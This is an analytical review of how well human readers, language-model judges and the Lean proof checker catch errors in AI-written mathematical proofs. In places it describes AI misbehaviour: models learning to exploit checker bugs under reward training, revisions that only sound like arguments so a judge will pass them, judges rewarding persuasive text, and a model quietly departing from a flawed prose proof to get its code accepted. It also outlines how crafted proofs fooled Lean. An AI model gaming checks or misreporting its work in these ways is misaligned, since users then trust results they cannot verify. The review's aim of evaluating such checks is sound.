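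Ratings for correctness and helpfulness were strongly correlated (0.83), but they sometimes diverged. One GPT-4 reply scored 2 for correctness, which meant several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness. It had the structure of a correct proof and named a theorem that would have worked if used properly. Other replies were entirely correct but so long-winded that participants found them only moderately helpful. Someone able to repair a wrong proof can find it a good starting point, so a user's report that a model was helpful doesn't show that its proof was correct.

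Before each conversation, participants also rated how confident they were that they could solve the problem alone. Some with low confidence later gave wrong proofs full marks for correctness. In the main text, Collins and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and no outside expert graded all the replies, so the study has no false acceptance rate. Without those grades, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness ratings is also harder to interpret. A participant who couldn't follow a proof may have based both ratings on the same general impression, which would make the two look more closely related than they are.

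These models are obsolete, but proofs from newer models are probably still hard to check by hand. GPT-4 often made algebraic slips that an undergraduate could find. Stronger models make fewer of them, and their remaining errors, such as applying a theorem where its conditions fail, take more knowledge to spot.

### Errors in mathematics written by people

Model error rates are hard to interpret without a human error rate for comparison. The mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes a recent human baseline in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He and others in the MathArena group had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, and search for explicit counterexamples to them. They then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity.

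| Result | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 36% | 61% |
| Edge case: the intended claim is clear, but the wording has a gap | 28% | 22% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30% | 16% |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 6% | 1.5% |

The method can catch a faulty proof only if the theorem is also false. It would have found nothing wrong with a paper that contained only the flawed 4k + 1 argument, because there are infinitely many primes of that form. It can also miss a false theorem if the counterexamples are hard to construct. The share of papers with a serious flaw in a proof could therefore be well above 6%. But one paper may contain dozens of proofs, so the error rate per proof may be much lower.

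Only two of the 137 papers in the second group had major errors. If the true rate had stayed at 6%, the chance of finding two or fewer would have been about 1%, so the drop is probably real. Gehrunger thinks it probably happened because some authors had already checked their papers with a model and fixed the errors it found. More than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged AI use in those months. He also mentions a less reassuring possibility, that models have more trouble finding errors in arguments that models helped to write.

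Refereeing removes some errors, but often less reliably than outsiders assume. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reviews studies of how it works. Interviews with editors of leading journals show that they first ask whether a result is important. Checking correctness comes later, takes a long time and doesn't guarantee that the proof is right. In 1993, questions from the referee Nick Katz exposed a gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took a year to repair. But Vladimir Voevodsky learned only long after publishing one of his major papers that it relied on a false lemma. He thought the error had survived because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail.

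### Cheap text and scarce readers

Checking proofs by hand was already difficult before models could write them. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) points out that only a few experts in the world may be able to follow the details of an argument that spans several fields. An uncorrected error in a basic result can also spread into everything built on it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. According to *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), Lean had verified 162 of them. First Proof's June round had needed thirty specialists to grade answers to ten problems. At that rate, grading solutions to 372 problems would take more than 1,100 specialists.

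Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have argued since 1979, originally with Alan Perlis, that proof is a social process in which people come to believe a theorem because others have read the proof, criticised it, simplified it and used the result elsewhere. This takes human attention, which is limited. Now that a company can produce arguments at almost no cost, they conclude, unread manuscripts will pile up faster than anyone can sort good from bad. They describe the company's release of these manuscripts, which leaves the sorting to others, as industrial pollution.

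They propose that a company choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone to explain the proof and answer questions. The society accepts nearly all reasonable abstracts, so acceptance doesn't show that the proof is correct. Instead, the audience would scrutinise the proof, and the speaker's reputation would suffer if it failed.

Mathematicians were selective about which proofs they checked long before this. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a long proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different positive squares. The reviewer declined to look for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle one and that few number theorists would agree to search for it. This was reasonable given the low success rate. If only one such proof in 1,000 is correct, even a careful reader who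 accepts one will probably be wrong. Fukui later found a gap in his proof.

The point about attention is the strongest part of DeMillo and Lipton's case. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) adds that the number of certified claims no longer depends on how many people are willing to produce them, so the 1979 argument now applies on a scale that DeMillo and Lipton could not have foreseen. But the evidence doesn't show that OpenAI's manuscripts were unusually error-prone. OpenAI soon withdrew or repaired 4.6% of its results, while about 6% of the arXiv papers in the earlier group had a major error. These figures come from different kinds of search and neither is a complete count, so they don't show which source is more reliable.

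No one has to read all 722 manuscripts. Specialists can skip manuscripts outside their field and start with the result that matters most to their own work. The burden of checking is heaviest when a result is important, few people can understand it, and the manuscript gives them little help.

### Whether a correct proof must also be understood

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that even a flawless argument can fall short of being a proof. They were responding to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that Levent Alpöge wrote with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. It consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean.

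They think a proof has to be something mathematicians can share and understand, and that it should give them insight into why the theorem is true. They acknowledge that proofs written by people often have gaps and small mistakes. But a reader who understands a proof doesn't have to take the author's word for the theorem, because anyone with the right training can in principle check it alone. Reading Alpöge's files at one line per second, without sleeping, would take a person 201 days.

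In a related objection, DeMillo and Lipton argue that a machine-verified proof nobody can read conveys only whether it was verified. Mathematicians also want the ideas, so that they can use them on other problems.

Fukui takes the opposite view of what certification requires. Once people have agreed on the exact formal statement, he argues, a program can check whether a proof establishes it, and no referee has to understand the argument first. He calls the later work of understanding why the theorem is true "the real scholarship", but says nobody has to finish it before accepting the theorem. That work had begun within five days, by which time others had produced a compact version of 112,827 lines and explanations for human readers were starting to appear.

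Fukui has the better argument about whether a theorem is true. A valid derivation from accepted axioms can't have a false conclusion, even if nobody finds it illuminating. The appeal to checking a proof oneself is also weaker in practice than in principle, since most mathematicians already accept most theorems on someone else's word. De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing about what mathematicians would lose if such proofs replaced readable ones, since nobody can teach from a single bit or adapt it to a new problem.

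When a person checks a proof, the two views lead to much the same advice. A reader can't find the false step in an argument they don't follow, so the proof has to be intelligible even if they only care whether it's correct. This is a good reason to ask a model for shorter steps, named theorems and explicit conditions.

### What a person's acceptance is worth

An acceptance is worth as much as it changes the odds that a proof is correct. In terms of odds, the precision formula becomes

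odds after acceptance = odds before × (1 − r)/f.

The factor (1 − r)/f is the rate at which the reader accepts correct proofs divided by the rate at which they accept wrong ones. The experiments show roughly how large it is for different readers. The last column is for a proof that has an even chance of being correct before the reader checks it.

| Readers | Basis for the estimate | Factor | Chance after acceptance |
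|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates judging at chance | First verdicts on four short proofs | 1 | 50% |
| Mathematics majors | 7 of 13 failed to reject a wrong proof | At most 1.9 | At most 65% |
| Research mathematicians | Accepted 0 of 24 wrong and 15 of 21 correct | At least 6 | At least 86% |
| Trained olympiad graders | About 90% agreement between graders | About 18 | About 95% |

The third row uses 12% for f, the highest plausible rate given 24 correct rejections. Those rejections covered only three wrong proofs, so the factor could be lower for a subtler error. The fourth row uses the agreement rate in the Open Proof Corpus. If two graders make independent mistakes and are equally likely to misjudge correct and wrong proofs, agreeing 90% of the time means each is wrong about 5% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, each could be wrong more often.

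These readers all had short proofs. Suppose a reader has time to check only 100 steps carefully and trusts the rest. If a wrong proof has one false step, equally likely to be anywhere, this reader always finds it in a 100-step proof. In a 200-step proof they miss it half the time, so their acceptance at most doubles the odds that the proof is correct. In a 1,000-step proof they miss it 90% of the time, so their acceptance multiplies those odds by at most about 1.1. It therefore matters a great deal which parts of a long proof the reader checked.

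Ten such readers could cover all 1,000 steps if each checked a different 100 rather than all starting at the beginning. Someone also has to check that the parts fit together and that none is missing. Fukui gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. Mathematicians announced the proof as complete in 1983, but one case remained open until 2004 and took more than 1,200 pages to settle. Even a dedicated panel cannot fully check some proofs. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture had some 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees reportedly said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the calculations.

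When several readers check the same proof independently, their factors multiply, which is why three readers did so much better than one in the earlier example. But suppose 2% of wrong proofs contain an error that everyone in the field would miss, such as a false lemma they all believe. Then f can't fall below 2%, and the odds that a proof is correct can't rise more than fiftyfold. A proof that starts with a 1% chance of being correct can reach at most about 34%, however many readers accept it. Readers who trained together, or who all trust the same author, may well miss the same errors.

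This gives some support to the social account of proof. People who apply a theorem test it differently from people who read its proof, because a false theorem may contradict something they already know. They are therefore less likely to make the same mistakes as the first readers. Finding an error can still take years, as it did with Voevodsky's lemma, and a new proof by a model has not yet been tested through use.

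A rejection can be much easier to confirm than an acceptance. A second reader has to go through the whole proof again to confirm that it is correct, but if a rejection identifies a false line and gives a counterexample, they can check just that. In the 4k + 1 argument, they only have to see that 9 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 and that its only prime factor is 3. Asking several readers for the exact line they doubt is therefore more useful than counting how many of them found the proof convincing.

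## Replacing the hand check with a model or a formal proof checker

Researchers with hundreds of proofs to grade can rarely find enough experts, so they usually use another language model, called a model judge. Alternatively, they can ask for proofs in a formal language and check them with a proof checker such as Lean. A model judge can grade proofs written in ordinary prose, but it accepts some wrong ones. A proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one.

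### Grading with a marking scheme

The simplest judge receives a problem, a proof and an instruction to score the proof. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges do better if they also see a published solution or a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn points. For one olympiad problem about polynomials, the scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of the three main steps. A flaw in the last step limits the total to 5 out of 7.

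Five experts scored 435 proofs of 145 competition problems, all written by models from 2025. The table shows how many points each judge's average score was above or below the experts' average:

| Judge | Sees only the proof | Also sees a solution | Also sees a marking scheme | Sees both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | +1.0 | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
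| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 |

Without a marking scheme, every judge gave scores that were too high. Providing only a solution hardly helped DeepSeek-R1, which may have been unable to identify which parts of it were essential to a proof. The best judge, ProofGrader, uses both a solution and a marking scheme, and combines several gradings of the same proof. Its scores differ from the experts' by 0.93 points on average.

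Ma and colleagues then used ProofGrader to choose the best of 16 proofs for each problem. Its choices averaged 4.14 out of 7 points, close to the 4.62 for the experts' choices and well above the 2.48 for those of a judge that only labels proofs "correct" or "incorrect". Even the experts' choices averaged well below 7 because, for many problems, none of the 16 proofs was complete.

Gemini 2.5 Pro derived the marking schemes from published solutions. Someone with a new theorem has no such solution to work from, so the first column is the best guide to how their judge will perform.

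### Wrong proofs that judges accept

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges with 48 experts on more than 1,300 proofs of university-level theorems. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, and the most lenient judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2%. If both figures cover the same proofs, Maverick accepted at least about 70% of the wrong ones. Even if it passed every proof the experts passed, the remaining 22.5 percentage points came from the 32.3% that were wrong. An acceptance by Maverick therefore multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by at most about 1.4, which is little better than an acceptance by the undergraduates who judged at chance.

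Stronger models also scored proofs too generously. Claude Opus 4.5's scores were too high by as much as 0.18 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gonzalez and colleagues found that it sometimes rewarded persuasive writing that lacked sound logic.

A common mistake for a model judge is to treat a fatal gap as a harmless omission. The experts' scale gives 0.25 to a proof with a fundamental logical failure and 0.9, a passing score, to one that only explains something poorly. The earlier proof that prime factorisation is unique says that "obviously" it makes no difference how we split the number. A model that has learned the theorem may fill in the missing argument and treat the gap as a matter of style.

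Model judges can also be too strict. Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat (2026), in *LemmaBench*, took lemmas from new research papers and had models prove them. When GPT-5 judged each of its own proofs as a whole, it accepted 29.6%. In a separate experiment, it had to approve every step, and it accepted only 15%. The researchers consider the step-by-step method too strict because the judge rejected steps for imprecisions that a person would ignore.

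They also asked mathematicians to review 44 of the proofs that judges had accepted in the first round of the test, in September 2025. Each model judged its own proofs:

| Model | Proofs it accepted | Accepted proofs that experts confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.3% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.9% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 67% |

About one in five accepted proofs was therefore wrong, although the judges were fairly strict. By these figures, about 10% of GPT-5's proofs were correct and accepted, and about 2% were wrong and accepted. Since most of the proofs were wrong, f was only 2% or 3%. As in the earlier precision examples, when few proofs are correct, even a small f means that a substantial share of the accepted proofs are wrong. Each model had only 10 to 20 reviews, so the differences between the three rows could be due to chance.

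Peyronnet and colleagues expect newer judges to be at least as reliable, but they have not yet had people check this. Their round from April 2026 gives a reason for doubt. These are the numbers of proofs that each judge accepted:

| Proofs written by | GPT-5.5 as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Gemini 3.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (120 proofs) | 49 | 62 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.1 (120 proofs) | 37 | 53 | 83 |
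| DeepSeek-R1 (110 proofs) | 30 | 45 | 57 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 graded the same 120 proofs by Gemini. The success rate was 31% under one model's grading and 69% under the other's, so the two models disagreed on at least 46 proofs, and one of them was wrong about each of those.

The table gives mixed evidence on whether judges favour their own proofs. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each accepted more of their own proofs than of any other model's, but Gemini's margin was four proofs, and DeepSeek-R1 also accepted more of GPT-5.5's proofs than of its own. In the step-by-step experiment, GPT-5 accepted 55 of its own proofs and 12 of Gemini 3 Pro's, while Gemini accepted 67 of GPT-5's and 57 of its own. GPT-5 may therefore have favoured its own proofs. But Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 125 of GPT-5's proofs and only 60 of its own. In these data, a judge's general leniency matters more than whose proof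 it is reading. A model can still miss an error in its own proof for the same reason it made it, so using a judge from a different developer is a sensible precaution.

### Revision loops and fault-finding

Many research systems use a prover–verifier loop, in which one model writes a proof, a judge lists its faults, and the first model revises it until the judge accepts it. The loop can repair real errors, but every revision also gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong proof. If the judge accepts 2.5% of wrong proofs and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 40% chance of accepting at least one of 20 wrong versions.

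The judge's feedback can make this worse. If the judge objects to the word "obviously" in the proof of unique factorisation, the writer may respond with a real argument or with a paragraph that only sounds like one. Either may satisfy the judge, and the writer will tend to produce whichever is easier, so the judge that guided the revisions should not also certify the result.

Model judges are more trustworthy when they find errors, because a person can check each error. People confirmed GPT-6.1 Sol's counterexamples to theorems in research papers, for instance, and 26 of the 29 errors that the judge flagged in the test on Euclid's *Elements*. Some false alarms waste only a little of the reader's time. When a judge finds no errors, the evidence is much weaker, because the judge may have missed one.

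### How a proof checker works

Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that decides whether to accept a proof. A finished Lean proof is one long expression built from simpler ones. If h is a proof that A implies B, and a is a proof of A, then the expression "h a" is a proof of B. The kernel compares symbols to confirm that the A in h is the same statement that a proves. This is Hilbert's rule from the definition of a formal proof, and the kernel applies it thousands or millions of times.

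People usually write short commands called tactics, which Lean turns into these expressions for the kernel. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this to cryptography, where a verifier checks a certificate without trusting whoever made it. The search for a proof can be complicated and unreliable, because the proof is accepted only if it passes the kernel's check.

A small example comes from Davis (2025), in *Gödel's Poetry*, a system that writes Lean proofs with several language models. The theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, "m is even" means that m = a + a for some number a. The model's proof takes such an a for m and a similar b for n, and offers a + b as the number that shows m + n to be even. It then calls a tactic for routine algebra to prove that

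(a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b).

If the model had mistakenly written a + 2b, the two sides would differ whenever b is not zero, so the tactic would fail and Lean would report an error. The model could then try again after losing only a few seconds.

For this reason, people usually describe proof checkers as having an f of zero. In practice it is slightly above zero, and a user has three things to check. The first is the word "sorry", which tells Lean to treat an unproved step as proved. Lean gives a warning, but the rest of the file still compiles.

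Extra axioms can also let a false proof through. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a proof of a few lines that Lean appeared to accept. It exploited a function that extracts part of a string. For a part at an enormous position, the function's definition gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. A command that relies on compiled code then "proved" that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows. Lean's kernel was not at fault, because the command had added an axiom that the compiled result was correct. One line of code makes Lean list a theorem's axioms, which reveals the added one.

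The third is a bug in the kernel, and Lean had two of these in July 2026. According to its release notes (Lean, 2026), Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. It mattered only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, and Lean's recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs was not affected. The second was more serious because, according to the notes for the 28 July release, it could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even under the recommended procedure.

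Ramana Kumar had used the second bug to publish a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, always eventually leads to 1. The Lean developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report, according to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

A user can protect against such bugs by running several kernels. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists four kernels, written by different people in three programming languages, and notes that disagreements between them reveal bugs. The second July bug did not affect nanoda, an independent kernel. But nanoda had its own bug at the time, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs.

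Checking a proof with two kernels therefore protects well against honest mistakes, because a proof that is wrong by accident is very unlikely to hit a different bug in each. It protects less well against a proof designed to fool them. Training by reward blurs this distinction, because a model rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof may learn to exploit a bug it comes across. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, the writer bets that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI. Kumar's false proof did not, because anyone who reviewed it could find the trick, and so could Claude.

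### The infinitude of primes in Lean

The formal version of Euclid's theorem says that for every n there is a prime p greater than n:

∀ n, ∃ p, p > n ∧ Prime p.

This is equivalent to there being infinitely many primes, because if there were only finitely many, n could be the largest. Lean's library already contains a proof, so a practised user could cite it in one line. Davis uses the theorem to show what his system does when it can't find a proof directly.

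The system first has a specialised model write complete proofs. After each failure, the model sees Lean's error messages and tries again, by default in up to 32 passes of two attempts. If all of these fail, GPT-5 writes an outline that splits the theorem into smaller statements, each with "sorry" in place of a proof. Lean checks that the outline would prove the theorem if the smaller statements were true. The system then works on each of them in the same way, and splits them further if necessary. For the primes, the outline has five parts:

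| Part | What it says | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For every n, some number P is the product of all primes up to n | Take P to be that product |
| 2 | The same as part 1 | The same reason |
| 3 | Some prime q divides P + 1 | P + 1 is above 1, and every integer above 1 has a prime divisor |
| 4 | Every prime q that divides P + 1 is greater than n | Otherwise q would also divide P, and so would divide 1 |
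| 5 | For every n there is a prime greater than n | Parts 3 and 4 together |

For n = 1 there are no primes to multiply. Lean defines the empty product as 1, so P + 1 = 2 and the new prime is 2. Prose proofs rarely mention this case, but the formal proof must cover it.

The outline is clumsy because part 2 repeats part 1 and part 5 is the theorem itself. Lean accepted the outline because any statement implies itself, so its acceptance doesn't show whether the theorem has become easier to prove. The program that works on part 5 has only a short deduction left if it can use parts 3 and 4, but otherwise it has to prove the original theorem from the beginning. A bad outline can't lead to a false result, because Lean checks the completed proof as a whole.

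The formal checker would also reject the common mistake of claiming that P + 1 is prime. If a model added this claim as a sixth part, no correct proof of it could exist, because for n = 13, P + 1 is 30031 = 59·509. The system would fail on that part until it tried a different outline. A person or a model judge might overlook the same claim in a prose proof.

### How far models have come with formal proofs

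*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 problems from advanced undergraduate and graduate courses. Experienced Lean users wrote the formal statements, and at least one other person reviewed each one. The models could search Lean's library and run code for up to 40 turns before submitting a proof, and the researchers rejected any proof that added an axiom.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best with 33.5%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 18.5% and GPT-5 with 17%. Weaker models often used up their turns searching the library for lemmas that don't exist, while the stronger ones ran code early and learned from the errors. Opus averaged over an hour and $1.34 per attempt, or about $4 per problem solved. Although it failed on two problems in three, a user who keeps only what Lean accepts still gets 67 proofs of the formal statements and no wrong ones, apart from the rare faults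 described above.

These models date from late 2025. By autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 could prove in Lean 47% of a selection of results from recent research papers, and AI systems were producing formal proofs of much larger results. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that the company fully formalised the results in Lean. At about the same time, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines according to Trail of Bits. About 45% of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

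Nobody could check 13 million lines by hand, but a reader who trusts the kernel needs to read only the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it has no access to what the author meant. A tiny slip can change the meaning completely. Suppose someone formalises Euclid's theorem with "implies" in place of "and":

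∀ n, ∃ p, p > n → Prime p.

This similar-looking statement is trivially true. We can choose p = 2 for every n, and because 2 is prime, the implication holds whether or not 2 is greater than n. Lean would accept a one-line proof of the statement, but that proof would not show that there are infinitely many primes.

Other slips come from Lean's conventions. When Lean divides whole numbers, it discards the remainder, so 3/2 is 1. An inequality that should contain n to the power 3/2 may therefore contain only n. A human reviewer missed this slip in a real project because the formula looked right.

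Formal definitions can also be wrong. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* describes formal statements of the prize problems. Its version of a problem from quantum physics is only a sketch, and a two-dimensional toy model satisfies it. Until September 2026, the definition it relied on also contained a contradictory condition. No physical theory could satisfy that definition, so any claim about all such theories could be proved.

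Sampling makes these errors more common among the proofs that Lean accepts. Suppose 2% of formal statements misstate the problem in a way that makes it easy, and a model proves 90% of those but only 10% of the faithful ones. About 16% of its successes are then proofs of the wrong statement. If the faithful statements are hard open problems and the model proves only 1% of them, the share rises to about 65%. The more surprising a success is, the more closely its formal statement needs to be checked.

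Some systems use another model for this check. Gödel's Poetry has a language model compare the formal statement with the original and reject it if the meaning has changed. This is useful, but it again relies on a model whose false acceptance rate nobody knows, and Lean can't check this step.

Reading a correct statement carefully also prevents exaggeration. According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the main theorem is that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution exists for all time. The official prize problem allows such a force, so the theorem answers it. But the theorem doesn't show that this can happen without an outside force.

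A commenter under *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) describes a gap between implementing what you wrote down and writing down the right thing. The commenter expects proofs that are easy to generate to narrow this gap, since people can revise a statement and try again. For example, someone who suspects a statement is too easy can ask the model to prove a version that ought to be false.

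### Whether the prose matches the formal proof

A formal proof often comes with a paper for people to read. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the formal proof doesn't guarantee that the paper is correct.

Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because the polynomial equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. They asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model used the correct factorisation instead, and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean accepted the proof might have believed that the original argument was sound.

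This happens because the model usually revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and Lean does not compare the code with the prose. If the prose contains an error, no faithful translation can pass, so the model has to depart from the text to get its code accepted.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found two clear mismatches. In one lemma, the paper bounds the derivatives of a solution using four further derivatives of a given function. The corresponding Lean theorems use five, so they prove something weaker. The difference arises because the two proofs sum different infinite series. In the other mismatch, the paper and the code give different bounds on an integral and derive them by different methods.

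Neither mismatch casts doubt on the main theorem. The given function is smooth, meaning that it has derivatives of every order, and the Lean proof reaches its conclusion with the weaker bound. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. But anyone who wants to use the four-derivative bound can't rely on Lean for it and will have to check the paper's proof by hand.

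They also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop and which no program can solve. This rules out a program that translates every possible text correctly, but people can still compare a particular paper with its code. The researchers did so themselves. When they told GPT-6 Astra where to look, it identified each of the two mismatches in about three minutes, but confirming them by hand was slow and delicate.

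### Reservations about relying on Lean

Some mathematicians object to how these results reach them. Asaf Karagila, a set theorist, had offered a bottle of whisky for a solution to a problem about the Partition Principle. Under this principle, if one set can be mapped onto a second, then the second can be matched one-to-one with part of the first. The principle follows from the axiom of choice, and the problem was whether the converse holds. OpenAI's October release included a paper with Lean code showing that it doesn't.

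Karagila (2026), in *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics*, declines to send the whisky. He found the paper muddled and oddly structured, and noted that it cited unpublished lecture notes, including his own. He had not looked at the Lean code, which was enormous and in a language he seldom uses. When some readers said that this disqualified his criticism, he answered with a post called "Why I don't trust Lean code from AI". He later wrote, in *Blog posts from 2026* (Karagila, 2026), that most mathematicians he had talked to were in no hurry to read OpenAI's papers.

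A badly written paper can accompany a valid formal proof, so his complaints about the paper are little evidence that the theorem is false. But a set theorist should normally be able to skim a solution in his field and see how the argument works, and he couldn't do that with this paper.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He follows Descartes in holding that mathematicians should accept a result only once they have tried to doubt it and failed. For example, anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle three times soon sees why it can't. A certificate from Lean provides the conclusion without that experience.

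Friedman is right that most people who accept a Lean proof are trusting something they haven't examined. But anyone can run the same file on their own computer, or through a kernel someone else wrote, without knowing who produced the proof. Readers can't recheck a referee's approval this way. Friedman's standard would also rule out much of what mathematicians already accept on someone else's word.

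The most practical reply is Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about teaching Lean to mathematicians. It argues that Lean code is important evidence, though not conclusive, and that kernel bugs don't make it worthless. According to the post, AI-written code must first pass some tests, which nobody has yet run systematically in many cases, including OpenAI's October papers.

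The same post notes that OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and that none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formal checking catches such errors, because three of the papers picked at random would all lack Lean code about 17% of the time.

Jason Rute called for clear guidance on such claims in December 2025 (Rute, 2025). He observed that many AI-written Lean proofs don't compile, so the first thing to check is whether a proof compiles. He would not forbid every extra axiom, because an author may need to assume an earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but he thinks each one makes the proof twice as hard to trust.

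### Whether sampling with a checker is a method of proof

Sampling attempts from a model until Lean accepts one produces a proof of the formal statement, provided the kernel is sound and the axioms are the usual ones. If a model judges the attempts instead of Lean, acceptance does not guarantee that the text is a correct proof.

Repeated sampling with an automated check cannot settle every question, because it stops when it finds a proof but never reports that no proof exists. For example, suppose one model had tried to prove the axiom of choice from the Partition Principle and the other standard axioms of set theory, while a second model tried to disprove it from the same assumptions. According to OpenAI's result, no such proof exists. No disproof exists either, provided the standard axioms are consistent. Both searches would have run forever, and their failures would have looked the same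 as those of a search that was about to succeed.
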